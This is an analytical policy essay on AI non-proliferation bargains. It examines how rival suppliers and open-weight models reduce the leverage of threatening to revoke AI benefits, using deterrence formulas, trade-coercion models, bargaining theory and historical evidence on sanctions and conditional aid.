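# How rival suppliers and open-weight models weaken the threat to withdraw AI benefits

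## What is being traded, and why does another supplier matter?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes thousands of specialised chips, hundreds of researchers and a budget that few governments could justify. Nearly all the companies that build them are American or Chinese. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind such systems at about ninety per cent. Most other states are customers, though some would like a larger role.

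Many people who study AI risk would prefer that states without frontier AI remain customers of the countries that have it. Each additional state racing to the frontier adds another place where an accident or a theft could happen, and another competitor with a reason to skimp on testing. One way to persuade a state not to join the race is to offer it benefits in exchange for a promise not to develop frontier AI. The countries that already have the technology supply part of what the state would have gained by building its own, in the form of use of the models, chips, or a share of the money. Such a benefit is called an inducement. Breakout, a term from nuclear arms control, means abandoning the promise and starting to build. Revocation means taking the benefit away after the state breaks its promise.

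The bargain has a precedent in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the treaty offered those states the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

A state with a middling AI programme has some reason to accept benefits in exchange for a promise not to build frontier AI. Its chance of reaching the frontier alone is small and the attempt is expensive, so a reliable flow of benefits may well be worth more. The promise is harder to keep, because once the benefits are flowing the state could take them and build anyway. The threat of revocation is meant to prevent this, but its strength depends on what alternatives the state would have if its supplier cut it off.

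### What the proposals offer

The broadest survey of possible benefits is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. It sorts the benefits by stage of production. A state might receive the inputs to AI, such as data, trained people and compute (the chips and data centres needed to train or run models), or it might receive access to finished models or a share of the profits. Much of the case for sharing concerns development in poorer countries and doesn't depend on attaching conditions. But the paper also describes two bargains. In one, access depends on joining an international safety agreement. In the other, the leaders share enough of their gains that "losing" the race looks less bad. The second needs a credible promise to share, and it can backfire. Some models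 of competition suggest that when a lagging state receives technology and starts to catch up, it has a better chance of winning and therefore more reason to race.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) similarly puts non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities alongside redistribution of economic gains and transfer of technology.

Dennis and colleagues observe that the United States and China both use offers of AI to win partners. They also warn that benefit sharing may turn out to be redundant, because most of the world can already use freely downloadable models near the frontier. But they do not combine these observations to ask how much access to AI a state would still have after a cut-off. They worry instead that the threat of revocation would give suppliers too much leverage, since a country that had built its public services on foreign models might have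 to adopt whatever policies the supplier demanded. This worry assumes that the country has no alternative.

A much stricter design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. Its researchers expect that AI far smarter than humans, built with anything like present methods, would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition that halts frontier AI development for everyone, themselves included. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure the size of a run. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that many. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia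 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility.

In exchange, members mostly get permission to keep owning such clusters and running existing AI on them. The coalition approves chip sales between members by default and refuses sales to outsiders by default, which Scher and colleagues present as a positive reason to join. Under the draft, outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet. According to the commentary, the coalition could also end these rentals and bar outsiders from using members' models.

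This draft deals with rival suppliers by bringing them all into the agreement. Both leading AI powers are founding members, and the coalition monitors the chip factories, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around ninety per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Revocation is only one of the penalties. The coalition's governing council can demand that a violator give up its hardware, call for sanctions, and recommend "protective actions" that extend to sabotage and military strikes. A state that did not mind losing its chips would still have reason to fear these other penalties, so a weak threat of revocation would damage this agreement less than one that relied on benefits alone. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using the many powerful models whose parameters developers have already published. The draft tries only to prevent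 large modifications to these models through further training.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) falls somewhere between these two. It describes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that trains frontier models and delivers them to participating states by one of two routes. The partnership can give users access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model running on someone else's machines. Or it can transfer the model itself to a licensed organisation inside the participating state, and that organisation then offers access locally. Users might not notice the difference, but it matters a great deal to a supplier that may one day want to cut the state off.

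### What a supplier can take back

A model's abilities reside in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When customers use a model through an API, the weights never leave the owner's servers. Such a model is called closed, and its owner can cut off a customer by refusing the next request. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this access as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, regardless of alliances, as happened in June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide.

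Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights and enough compute to run them needs nothing further from the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has posted for the public to download. The licensed organisation in the second route is an intermediate case because it holds a private copy. The supplier can cancel the licence, but the file is on a server in the recipient's territory, and a government that has decided to break a treaty on frontier AI will probably be willing to keep the file anyway.

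The same distinction applies to compute. Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud services as it likes. A chip supplier can refuse to send more chips, but those already delivered keep working. Because AI chips typically last only a few years, the supplier regains leverage as they wear out. Chipmaking equipment leaves the supplier with less leverage. A country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave with many years of production ahead of it, so the draft by Scher and colleagues controls equipment more tightly than chips. It also requires a departing member to give twelve months' notice and, within that time, to hand its large clusters and chipmaking equipment over to approved control or permanently disable them. A state leaving on good terms might comply, but one intent on breakout would have strong reason not to. Scher and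 colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which left the nuclear treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed.

Future payments of money are easy to stop, but money is also the benefit with the closest substitutes. Dennis and colleagues consider cash advantageous because recipients can spend it on anything, including things unrelated to AI. That flexibility also makes another donor's dollar just as useful, whereas a model that only one company can build has no equivalent replacement.

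Knowledge is the hardest benefit to withdraw. Once a supplier has trained a state's engineers or explained how to run a large training job, it cannot take that back. The knowledge also increases what the state could do alone, so losing the other benefits would harm it less.

Recipients have reason to prefer benefits that are hard to revoke. Dennis and colleagues note that a state that has planned around a benefit and then loses it can end up more vulnerable than if the offer had never come. Suppliers may break their word too. A cautious recipient will therefore ask for chips, weights and training, while a cautious supplier will offer an API. The easier a benefit is to revoke, the more the recipient has to trust the supplier not to revoke it over an unrelated quarrel.

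### What the state can get instead

A supplier's ability to withdraw a benefit gives it power only if the customer would find the benefit hard to replace. The economist Albert Hirschman made this point about trade between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany and its smaller neighbours in mind. He used the term "influence effect" for the power a country gains over a trading partner because it can interrupt their trade. A small country that sells tobacco to Germany can ignore German demands if it could sell the crop elsewhere at a slightly lower price. It has much more reason to comply if no other buyer wants that quantity or variety, even though the volume of trade could be the same in both cases.

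The same reasoning applies to an AI inducement. A state's outside option is the best it can obtain after being cut off. The supplier's leverage is the value of the benefit minus the value of that option, so even a very valuable benefit gives little leverage if the replacement is nearly as good. If access to a frontier model is worth $10 billion a year to a state and the best replacement is worth $8 billion, revocation costs the state $2 billion a year. A fuller model would also include the chance of detection and the gain from a successful breakout.

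For AI, the outside option takes two main forms. The first is a rival supplier. A state that the United States has cut off can turn to China, or the reverse. The rival can offer its newest models, servers to run them on, and engineers to help. But it has its own interests, and it can attach conditions, raise its price once the customer has no alternative, or withdraw as well. A state that switches becomes dependent on the new supplier, but it may still be better off, especially if it can get the two suppliers to bid against each other before it commits.

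The second form is a downloaded open-weight model, which nobody can switch off. Dennis and colleagues accept that, under some forms of access, recalling a widely distributed capability is practically impossible. But the state has to find the compute to run the model, and the copy will not improve much by itself while frontier models get better. Developers can also decline to publish the next version.

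These two forms partly overlap. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba have replaced American ones such as Meta as the leaders in open-weight releases. A state that counts on the next free model therefore depends partly on the same companies, and the same government above them, that would be its rival supplier.

A state can acquire an outside option without intending to cheat. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small and middle powers hedge with open-weight models because a producer state might cut them off arbitrarily. A supplier can't easily object to this precaution, even though it weakens the supplier's threat to withdraw AI benefits.

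Leverage depends on what a state can get after a breach, and the market beforehand is a poor guide to that. A state in good standing may have American and Chinese vendors competing for its business, but once it breaks the agreement, each vendor has to decide whether to deal with a violator. A rival outside the agreement may welcome the new customer, while a rival inside it has promised not to supply violators. The rival inside also has a motive to keep that promise, since it accepted limits of its own in exchange for everyone else's restraint. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a member that shipped chips to a violator without the coalition's approval would itself be in breach.

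That refusal is likely but not certain. The same draft requires the United States and China to agree before the governing council takes any action, so either could block a finding against a friendly country and keep supplying it. Bringing the rival into the agreement strengthens the agreement because a violator can no longer count on the rival for supply, but the violator might still get it.

A state that already holds a model's weights doesn't need anyone else's agreement to keep using them. Copies and chips acquired before the breach keep working after it. A government planning a breakout would therefore download the weights first and buy its hardware while the other members were still willing to sell.

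## How much leverage is left when the recipient can switch?

A state that would lose $2 billion a year by breaking its promise may still break it if it expects to gain enough. The loss would probably deter a breakout worth $5 billion in total, because it recurs every year, but probably not one worth $50 billion. Judging a threat of revocation therefore requires comparing a stream of future losses with an immediate gain.

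### When revocation deters

Suppose the state receives a benefit worth b in every period, say a year. If it breaks out, it makes a one-off gain of G, which is what the attempt is worth to the state after costs and allowing for the chance of failure. The supplier notices, and from the next period on the state has only its outside option, worth o per period. Governments care less about the distant future than about the present, so a dollar next period counts as δ (delta) dollars today, where δ is between 0 and 1. A dollar in the period after that counts as δ², and so on.

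A state that breaks out loses b − o in every later period. Valued today, the losses are δ(b − o), then δ²(b − o), then δ³(b − o) and so on without end, and this series adds up to δ(b − o)/(1 − δ). Revocation deters breakout if the gain is no larger than that sum:

G ≤ δ(b − o)/(1 − δ)

Suppose the benefit b is 10 and the gain from breaking out G is 50, both in billions of dollars, and δ is 0.9. Then δ/(1 − δ) is 9, so a state that breaks out loses nine times the gap between the benefit and its outside option. A state with no alternative would lose 90, far more than it could gain. If the alternative is worth 4, the loss is 54 and the threat still works. If it is worth 5, the loss is 45 and the state does better by breaking out. The threat stops working when the alternative is worth more than about 4.44.

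In this example, the threat of revocation deters breakout only if the residual share, the fraction of the benefit's value that the outside option cannot replace, is at least 56 per cent. The threat therefore fails even if the supplier's product is twice as good as anything else on offer. The required share depends on how much breakout is worth to the recipient. If breakout were worth only 20, revocation would deter it until the value of the alternative reached about 7.8. If breakout were worth more than 90, revocation would fail even against a state with no alternative.

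Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) make the same comparison in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, which describes firms that order goods, receive them, and then either pay or keep the goods without paying. A supplier never again delivers to a firm that has cheated it. The firm pays as long as the one-off gain from cheating is no larger than the discounted value of the access it would lose.

That value depends on who else is still selling. A firm that cheats one of two suppliers offering much the same thing loses little if only that supplier stops delivering, but if both stop, it loses everything it got from either. Clayton and colleagues call this coordinated punishment a joint threat, and they trace the power of countries like the United States and China to their ability to organise such threats. An AI agreement that includes the rival supplier makes a joint threat possible.

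The result also depends heavily on δ. With δ at 0.95, the multiplier rises from 9 to 19, and the alternative can be worth almost 7.4 before the threat fails. With δ at 0.8, the multiplier is 4, so even a state with no alternative would lose only 40 and would break out. A government has a low δ if it expects to lose office soon or believes the next few years will decide the AI race.

An unreliable supplier weakens its own threat in a similar way. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in each period that the supplier cuts off a state that has kept its promise, over an unrelated quarrel. Because the state might lose the benefit anyway, its expected loss from breaking out, with the alternative at 4, falls from 54 to about 35, which is too little for the threat of revocation to deter it.

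The basic condition also assumes that the supplier catches every violation within one period. If punishment is uncertain, the state's expected loss is the full loss multiplied by the probability of punishment. A state with no alternative would lose 90, so a 56 per cent chance of punishment is enough to deter it. A state with an alternative worth 4 would lose only 54, so it must think punishment about 93 per cent likely, which leaves little room for weak monitoring. Slow detection also weakens deterrence. If the supplier needs two extra periods to notice a violation and keeps delivering in the meantime, the loss of 54 shrinks to less than 44.

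*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models secret advances and responses in more detail. It considers an agreement between rival powers to pause frontier AI, which is held together by the gains from mutual restraint, not by a supplier's benefits. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, each passing month shortens both the time a secret cheater needs to reach the frozen frontier and the time the others have to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. An agreement built on benefits would face the same trend. Revocation hurts a violator most while it still lacks a frontier model. Once it has its own, it no longer needs the supplier's, so the formula is accurate only if G includes the value of that replacement.

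### When switching takes time

So far the state has moved to its alternative as soon as the supplier cuts it off. In practice it may need time to find a new supplier, rewrite software or obtain chips. Suppose that it gets nothing for k periods and then receives o. It loses the whole benefit for the first k periods and only the difference after that, which gives a total loss of

δ[b(1 − δ^k) + (b − o)δ^k]/(1 − δ)

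With the alternative at 5, a delay of one period raises the loss from 45 to 49.5, just short of what the supplier needs. A delay of two periods raises it to 53.55 and restores deterrence. Waiting k periods for an option worth o is equivalent to having an option worth o × δ^k at once, so the two-period delay reduces the 5 to 4.05, which is below the tipping point of 4.44.

| Value of the alternative per period | Loss if the state switches at once | Loss after a two-period delay |
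|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 72 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 54 | 60.8 |
| 5 | 45 | 53.6 |
| 8 | 18 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 17.1 |

Breakout is worth 50 in every row, so the threat works wherever the loss is at least 50. A two-period wait for the alternative makes a failing threat work in only one of these rows. For the threat to work, the state would have to wait six periods if the alternative is worth 8, and eight periods if it is as good as the benefit itself.

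These are long waits if a period is a year. With the alternative at 5, the interruption has to last a little over thirteen months before revocation deters again. An interruption of three months raises the loss only from 45 to about 46. Switching software from one company's model to another's is unlikely to take thirteen months, though replacing a data centre full of chips might.

The state can also shorten the delay, since it decides when to break out. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) argue that a target can blunt an economic threat by changing its plans in advance. They distinguish threats, which make refusal worse, from inducements, which make acceptance better. Threats push the target to prepare alternatives. Inducements do this less because they leave the outside option unchanged. An AI benefit begins as an inducement, but once hospitals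 and ministries depend on it, the possibility of losing it works like any other threat.

An unprepared country can suffer severe early losses when trade is cut off. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) simulate the short-run effects of ending trade between any two of eighty economies. Prices stay fixed, and buyers turn to their other existing suppliers of the same input, in proportion to what they already buy from each. Some of the lost trade is not replaced. In these simulations, Vietnam loses a tenth of its economic activity after a break with China. Canada and Mexico each lose about a tenth after a break with the United States, which loses about one per cent or less in either case.

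These figures cover all trade between two countries, so they are a poor guide to the losses from an AI cut-off, but the mechanism applies better. If buyers can expand only the relationships they already have, a state that buys a little from a rival supplier every year is paying to shorten the delay in switching if it is cut off. The simulations also bear on whether a supplier would carry out its threat, since it would lose a customer by doing so. In the median pair of countries, one side inflicts more than four times the loss it suffers. A large supplier can usually bear the loss from cutting off a small customer.

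### Why a small alternative removes so much power

The deterrence condition takes the value of the outside option as given, so it does not show how fast that value rises as rivals gain ground. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the most developed treatment of that question, in a model applied to trade and finance. In the model, a dominant country threatens to cut foreign firms off from everything that it and its partners sell them unless they meet a demand. A firm that accepts bears the cost of the demand but keeps all its suppliers, while a firm that refuses avoids that cost but has to manage with the suppliers that remain. The dominant country can therefore demand no more than the gap between what the firm earns with all its suppliers and what it would earn after a cut-off. Clayton and colleagues measure power as this gap in percentage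 of profits, and the gap is equivalent to b − o in the deterrence condition.

To estimate the gap they need to know how badly a cut-off would hurt. They treat a country's imports of, say, financial services as a bundle from several foreign suppliers whose products differ somewhat. When the dominant country withdraws its part, the cost of assembling an equally useful bundle of imports rises by a factor of

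(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

Here ω (omega) is the share of spending on the bundle that went to the dominant country. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily buyers move between suppliers. If σ is 3, a supplier that becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to the others sells about 3 per cent less relative to them. The formula applies when σ is above 1. In this calculation, the bundle costs more because buyers have to use products that suit them less well, not because any supplier raises its price.

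With σ at 3, the factor is the square root of 1/(1 − ω). A supplier with 95 per cent of the market can therefore multiply the cost by the square root of 20, or about 4.5, if it withdraws. The factor is only 2.6 for a supplier with 85 per cent of the market, and 1.4 for one with half. When rivals grow from 5 to 15 per cent of the market, the cost increase that the leader can threaten falls from about 350 per cent to about 160 per cent, even though the leader still has almost six times the sales of all its rivals together.

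The effect is so large because a state that has lost access to the leading supplier has only the others to rely on. If their combined share grows from 5 to 15 per cent, the supply open to that state triples, whereas growth from 50 to 60 per cent adds only a fifth. The first serious alternative therefore does more to free a customer than any later one of the same size.

The decline is steeper still where products are hard to substitute. Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 1.78 for financial services. At that value, the cost factor falls from about 19 to about 8 when a supplier's market share drops from 90 to 80 per cent. Their full measure also accounts for domestic production and the share of a country's budget spent on each kind of input, so power over a whole economy is much smaller than these cost factors might suggest.

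The same arithmetic makes allies valuable to a supplier. In 2019 the average country bought 22 per cent of its imported financial services from the United States and 78 per cent from the United States and its allies combined. For a country with those shares, the formula gives a factor of about 1.4 if the United States acts alone and about 7 if the whole group acts. A single important supplier that declines to join can therefore greatly weaken the threat.

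Russia is a shaky example. After the 2014 sanctions, it built its own financial messaging system and tried to rely less on Western finance. In one data series, the American-led group's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from around 93 per cent to about 84 per cent. Russia also spent less on foreign finance overall. Clayton and colleagues calculate that these changes roughly halved the group's financial power over Russia, but they do not consider the evidence conclusive. The series relies on interpolated and estimated data, and another dataset shows an almost stable share over the whole period.

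The power that a leader loses does not pass to the rival. Suppose that, with σ at 3, the leader has 90 per cent of a market and the rival 10 per cent. Losing the leader multiplies the cost of the bundle by about 3.2, while losing the rival adds only about 5 per cent. The customer can therefore resist the leader more easily and has little to fear from the rival. This holds only while both are selling, because a state that the leader has cut off depends entirely on whoever remains. Even so, governments have a strong reason to welcome a small second supplier, and Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain a good deal of security by diversifying in a few critical inputs. A dominant supplier that foresees this may do better by limiting its coercion in advance.

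### Where the trade model fits AI badly

Clayton and colleagues assume that the other suppliers charge the same prices after a cut-off as before. That is reasonable for a small country buying in a large world market, but less so for a state that has broken an AI agreement and has only one willing supplier left, because that supplier can raise its price. The state's outside option would then be worse than the formula implies, and the original supplier would have more leverage. Nobody can raise the price of a model the state has already downloaded, although if the state runs it on rented chips, the chips' owner can charge more for them.

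Their time horizon also fits AI poorly. The calculation describes a medium run in which buyers have fully rearranged their purchases but have not had time to build new industries. It ignores the disruption of the first weeks, which could matter a lot to a state that runs its tax office or cyber defences on a foreign model. It also holds product quality fixed, while AI developers replace their models every few months. By the time a state has finished adjusting, both the alternative and the frontier model it lost may have improved greatly, and o depends on how far the alternative trails the frontier model.

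The formula also assumes that inputs are divisible, so that a buyer can take a little less from one supplier and a little more from another. Steel and bank loans roughly fit this assumption, but AI models are less divisible. If a task requires an ability that only the frontier model has, a hundred copies of a weaker model may be no help. If the weaker model can do the task, the state needs only one copy of the weights, which it can run on as many machines as it has. The loss for any single task may therefore be nearly total or close to zero, so the value of the alternative depends on which tasks the state cares about most.

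This is a particular problem for ω because the formula uses spending on alternatives to measure how good they are, which works badly when an alternative is free. If a government spends its whole budget for AI models on American services, ω is 1 and the formula gives the United States unlimited leverage. Yet an open-weight model that the government has never downloaded might do four-fifths of the work. Market share can also make a customer look more independent than it is, because a cheap rival may win a large share of the market with simple jobs while the frontier model alone handles the few that matter to national security.

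Market shares are therefore poor evidence of leverage in AI, and direct comparisons of model capabilities are better. The broader lesson about small alternatives probably still holds. Lumpiness may even strengthen it, because the first adequate model available can replace a frontier model across a whole class of tasks at once.

### Signing is one decision and complying is another

A better outside option may get a state better terms only if the state would otherwise leave for it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) predict this for bargainers in *An Outside Option Experiment*, because the other side can ignore a threat to leave for something worse than the deal on the table. They reject the usual method of giving each side its outside option plus a share of whatever agreement adds, which implies that a better option lets a state ask for more. In the experiment they ran, their prediction did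 well against the conventional one.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the formal version. Two equally patient parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and both lose from delay. When offers follow each other quickly, they split the sum almost equally. If one party can walk away after hearing an offer and take an option elsewhere, the division changes only when that option is worth more than the party's share, in which case the party receives exactly the option's value. For example, if a supplier and a state are dividing 20 per period, a state with an option worth 8 still gets 10, whereas the conventional method would give it 14. A state with an option worth 12 gets 12.

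In the case of AI, a state that refuses to sign keeps its other sources of AI and remains free to build. With the earlier numbers (b at 10, δ at 0.9 and breakout worth 50) and an alternative worth 4.8 per period, refusing is worth 98 today, of which 48 comes from the alternative and 50 from building. Signing and complying is worth 100, so by the outside-option principle the supplier doesn't have to improve its offer. Once the state has signed, however, it can gain 50 by breaking out and would lose only 46.8 through revocation, so it will sign on the original terms and then break them.

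With these numbers, the problem arises only if the alternative is worth between 4.44 and 5. The range is wider if the benefits make breakout more attractive. Suppose that building is worth 20 to the state at the time of signing, and 50 after several years of foreign chips and training. The state then does better to refuse only if the alternative is worth more than 8, but the threat of revocation still fails above 4.44. Anywhere between those two values, the supplier would see no sign of trouble in the negotiations.

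If building is worth 50 from the start, the state will sign if the benefit exceeds its alternative by at least 5 per period, but it will keep its promise only if the margin is at least about 5.56. The thresholds differ because a violator collects one more period of benefits before the supplier reacts, and the gap grows if detection is slow. A supplier that offers only the smallest benefit the state will accept therefore gets an agreement that the state will break. In the trade model of Clayton and colleagues, the dominant country does push its targets to that limit, but the model leaves out cheating after acceptance. A supplier of AI benefits has to offer more than the minimum so that the state has enough to lose by cheating, and whenever the alternative improves by 1, the benefit has to rise by 1 as well.

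The form of the alternative can also affect the price. Binmore and colleagues distinguish between an option that a party can take only by leaving the talks and what it receives while the talks continue. In a wage dispute, what each side lives on during the strike influences the settlement. An exclusive contract with a rival supplier is the first kind of alternative, because taking it ends the talks. An open-weight model is the second kind, because it keeps working during the negotiations, like a striker's income from part-time work. Suppose again that the parties are dividing 20, and ignore the value of building. If the state gets 4 per period from a free model while it waits and the supplier gets nothing, the state ends up with 12, which is the 4 it already had plus half of the remaining 16. With a rival's contract worth the same 4, the state's share would have stayed at 10.

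The supplier provides a larger benefit in that case, so the state loses more if it breaches the agreement. With the alternative at 4, the state loses 72 from revocation when the benefit is 12, compared with 54 when it is 10. A free model therefore weakens compliance less if it also raises the benefit the state demands for signing.

The outside-option principle depends on the rules of the negotiation. Binmore and colleagues note that if a party can walk away immediately after the other side turns down its offer, as in a quick deal over the telephone, a bluff may succeed and several outcomes are possible. Abreu and Manea's *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* studies a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. The principle holds if the parties' strategies depend only on the current situation. If strategies can also depend on what happened earlier, the seller may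 get any price from half of the higher buyer's valuation up to all of it. A state with American and Chinese suppliers competing for its contract might therefore get better terms even when the weaker bid is well below what it already has, but this doesn't change the calculation the state makes after signing.

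## Have sanctions and aid conditions failed when another patron stepped in?

After the United States imposed sanctions on Cuba in 1960, the Soviet Union sent the island massive aid, and the Castro government survived. Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors, who compiled a widely used record of economic sanctions, used the term "black knight" for a third state that makes up for what a sanctioned state has lost. Most of the early statistical studies did not find that sanctions work less often when a black knight appears, although we would expect this if leverage depends on the outside option.

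### A better measure of outside help

Those studies relied on a yes-or-no indicator that Hufbauer's team had coded for each sanctions episode. It was coded yes if any state gave the target significant help at any point, so one large loan early in a twenty-year embargo would have counted the same as two decades of subsidies. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early argues that this measure hid the effect because it ignored how much help arrived, when it came and how many states gave it.

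Early studied 96 cases of US sanctions between 1950 and 2002, using two measures that change from year to year. The first identifies countries that account for at least 5 per cent of the target's trade and have greatly increased that trade since the sanctions began. The second is the total foreign aid the target receives. The study counts sanctions as successful if the target gives in, and as failed if the United States lifts them without getting what it wanted.

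The effect appears with these measures. In a summary of the results, *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014), Early reports that support from even one such trading partner makes sanctions 30 per cent less likely to succeed in that year and makes the United States 7 per cent more likely to give up. An aid increase of around $230 million makes success about 9 per cent less likely and failure 41 per cent more likely. A comparable fall makes success 9 per cent more likely and failure 30 per cent less likely.

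These are presumably relative changes, since even whole episodes of sanctions succeed only 23 to 34 per cent of the time. Suppose a target without help has a 5 per cent chance each year of giving in. Help from one trading partner would reduce that to 3.5 per cent, and the chance that the target gives in within ten years would fall from about 40 per cent to about 30 per cent. A single black knight of this kind seriously weakens sanctions but doesn't make them useless, though many targets have more than one.

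Both measures have weaknesses. *Sanctions Enforcement*, a set of course notes, asks what justifies a cutoff of 5 per cent and whether the results would hold with a different one. A country's trade can also grow because its economy is healthy, which would itself make it easier for the government to resist the sanctions. The aid measure counts money from every donor, so it doesn't isolate aid from a rival. A target's total aid may fall because its other donors have joined the sanctions.

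### Help for profit and help for politics

Most of the help Early describes came from businesses looking for profit. Sanctions leave the target short of goods and willing to pay more, and traders gather wherever they can most easily sell to it. Their governments often protect this trade. America's closest military allies were far more likely than other countries to become important trading partners of states it had sanctioned, partly because the alliance gave them political cover.

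The United Arab Emirates formed a defensive alliance with the United States in 1994 but kept expanding its trade with Iran. In 2012, after the European Union had cut Iran off from the main network for international bank messages, Turkey's gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Couriers carried much of the gold in hand luggage, and Early concludes that it went on to Iran. Britain, West Germany, Italy and Japan all increased their trade with South Africa after the United States imposed sanctions over apartheid, even though each had limited sanctions of its own. The South African government eventually gave way, and most accounts give the sanctions some of the credit.

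A state that helps a target for political reasons usually gives aid, which costs it money. Such patrons are rare, according to Early, because they need both a strong motive and a large budget. They are also hard to replace, whereas a target that loses a profit-seeking trading partner can often find another. North Korea depended heavily on Soviet support by the late 1980s, and when the Soviet Union collapsed, it could no longer feed its people. China then took over as patron, and by 2012 it accounted for 84 per cent of North Korea's trade.

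Early's work gives mixed evidence on whether political help is enough on its own. *Unmasking the Black Knights* (2011) found that politically motivated black knights had a strong effect only in combination with commercial ones. Early's later book found that aid had an effect of its own, but it measured total aid, not whether the target had a patron. Both analyses found that traders matter, so the evidence about them is stronger.

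### Sanctions that never happen

Bhattathiripad and Veetil studied who starts sanctions. They used simulations to estimate what each side would lose if two countries stopped trading, and applied their model to 36 decisions made between 1998 and 2022 to begin restricting trade. In 32 of them, the side that acted stood to lose a smaller share of its economy than the target did. In the median decision, the target would have borne 94 per cent of the combined loss. In a larger database, the side that acted was the stronger one in 170 of 185 episodes.

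The United States and China made 17 of the 36 decisions, and they are stronger than nearly every other country, so the stronger side was almost bound to be the one acting in those cases. But in the larger database, the stronger side also acted in 94 of the 109 episodes in which neither country was a sender.

The model therefore predicts fairly well who will use economic pressure, but this test doesn't show whether the pressure works. By Early's count, US sanctions with a political aim have failed almost two-thirds of the time, despite America's advantage over all its trading partners. Even a target that loses ten times as much as the sender may lose less than it would by giving in.

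Governments also choose which disputes to impose sanctions in, so the sanctions on record are not a random sample. Wei argues in *Opening New Doors* that a potential black knight can stop sanctions before they start. After the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the United States declined to sanction Saudi Arabia, partly because it feared pushing the kingdom towards China and towards Russia, which could sell it weapons. Databases of sanctions don't count this case as a failure because no sanctions began.

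Wei also cites a survey in Japan by Kohno and colleagues, which found less public support for halting aid when a rival with competing security interests was ready to replace it. A rival thus weakens a threat both by reducing what the target would lose and by making the supplier less willing to act, since withdrawing would hand a customer to a competitor. The formula for leverage includes only the first effect.

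Counts of imposed sanctions also leave out threats that worked, since a target with no other backer may concede as soon as it is threatened. These counts therefore miss states that gave in because they had no alternative, as well as states that were never sanctioned because they had a good one. Both omissions probably make black knights look less important than they are.

Early's finding that outside help weakens sanctions is plausible, but the exact percentages deserve less confidence because outsiders choose which targets to help. Some of those choices could exaggerate the effect of their help. Traders may prefer a government that looks likely to survive anyway, and America's allies may keep trading when they consider its demands unreasonable, which a target is more likely to resist with or without them. But patrons sometimes rescue the weakest targets, as China did with North Korea partly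 because it feared a collapse on its border, and that would make their help look less effective than it is.

### Western aid after the Soviet Union

Conditional aid is more like an AI inducement than sanctions are. During the Cold War, an African government that disliked Western conditions could hope for help from Moscow. *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (Dunning 2004) reanalysed data on sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997, in which more foreign aid was associated with slightly more democracy. It found this small effect only in the years after the Cold War.

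Dunning argues that recipients complied because Western threats became more credible, rather than because the recipients had lost their alternative. While Western governments were competing with the Soviet Union for allies, their threats to cut off undemocratic governments were not very credible. Once the competition ended, they could carry out those threats with less concern about losing allies.

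In the model of deterrence, losing the Soviet alternative lowers the value of the outside option, while in Dunning's explanation the probability of punishment rises. Either change would make conditions more effective, and both happened at about the same time. They also share a cause, since Western donors worried about losing allies largely because those allies could turn to the Soviet Union.

Donors' aims and methods also changed after the Cold War. McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* cites research showing that donors put more money into promoting democracy and gave more technical assistance, which rulers find hard to turn into favours for their supporters. These changes might have strengthened the link between aid and democracy even if Soviet aid had continued. Dunning's data also stop in 1997, only six years after the Soviet Union dissolved. The result fits the idea that rivals weaken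 conditions, but the effect of recipients losing an alternative can't be separated from the effect of donors' new priorities.

Conditions can also fail for reasons that have little to do with a rival. In 1986 the US Congress authorised the president to restrict aid to countries that routinely opposed American positions at the United Nations. Devpolicy Blog's *All (geo)politics is local* (2024) describes a study by Kegley and Hook, who found no association between aid and voting with the United States either before the law or in the three years after it. They suggest that many recipients thought the disadvantages of obeying outweighed the value of the aid, and they note that American agencies applied the policy inconsistently.

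### Chinese money and the World Bank's terms

If the Soviet Union's disappearance made Western conditions more effective, China's rise as a donor should have made them less so. McLean cites a 2017 study by Xiaojun Li as evidence that Chinese aid gives recipients less reason to comply with Western conditions. The study complements Dunning's test by examining a rival's arrival instead of its departure. But research on Brazil, Russia, India and China finds that they direct aid to countries with weak institutions, which might have made less progress towards democracy even without Chinese aid.

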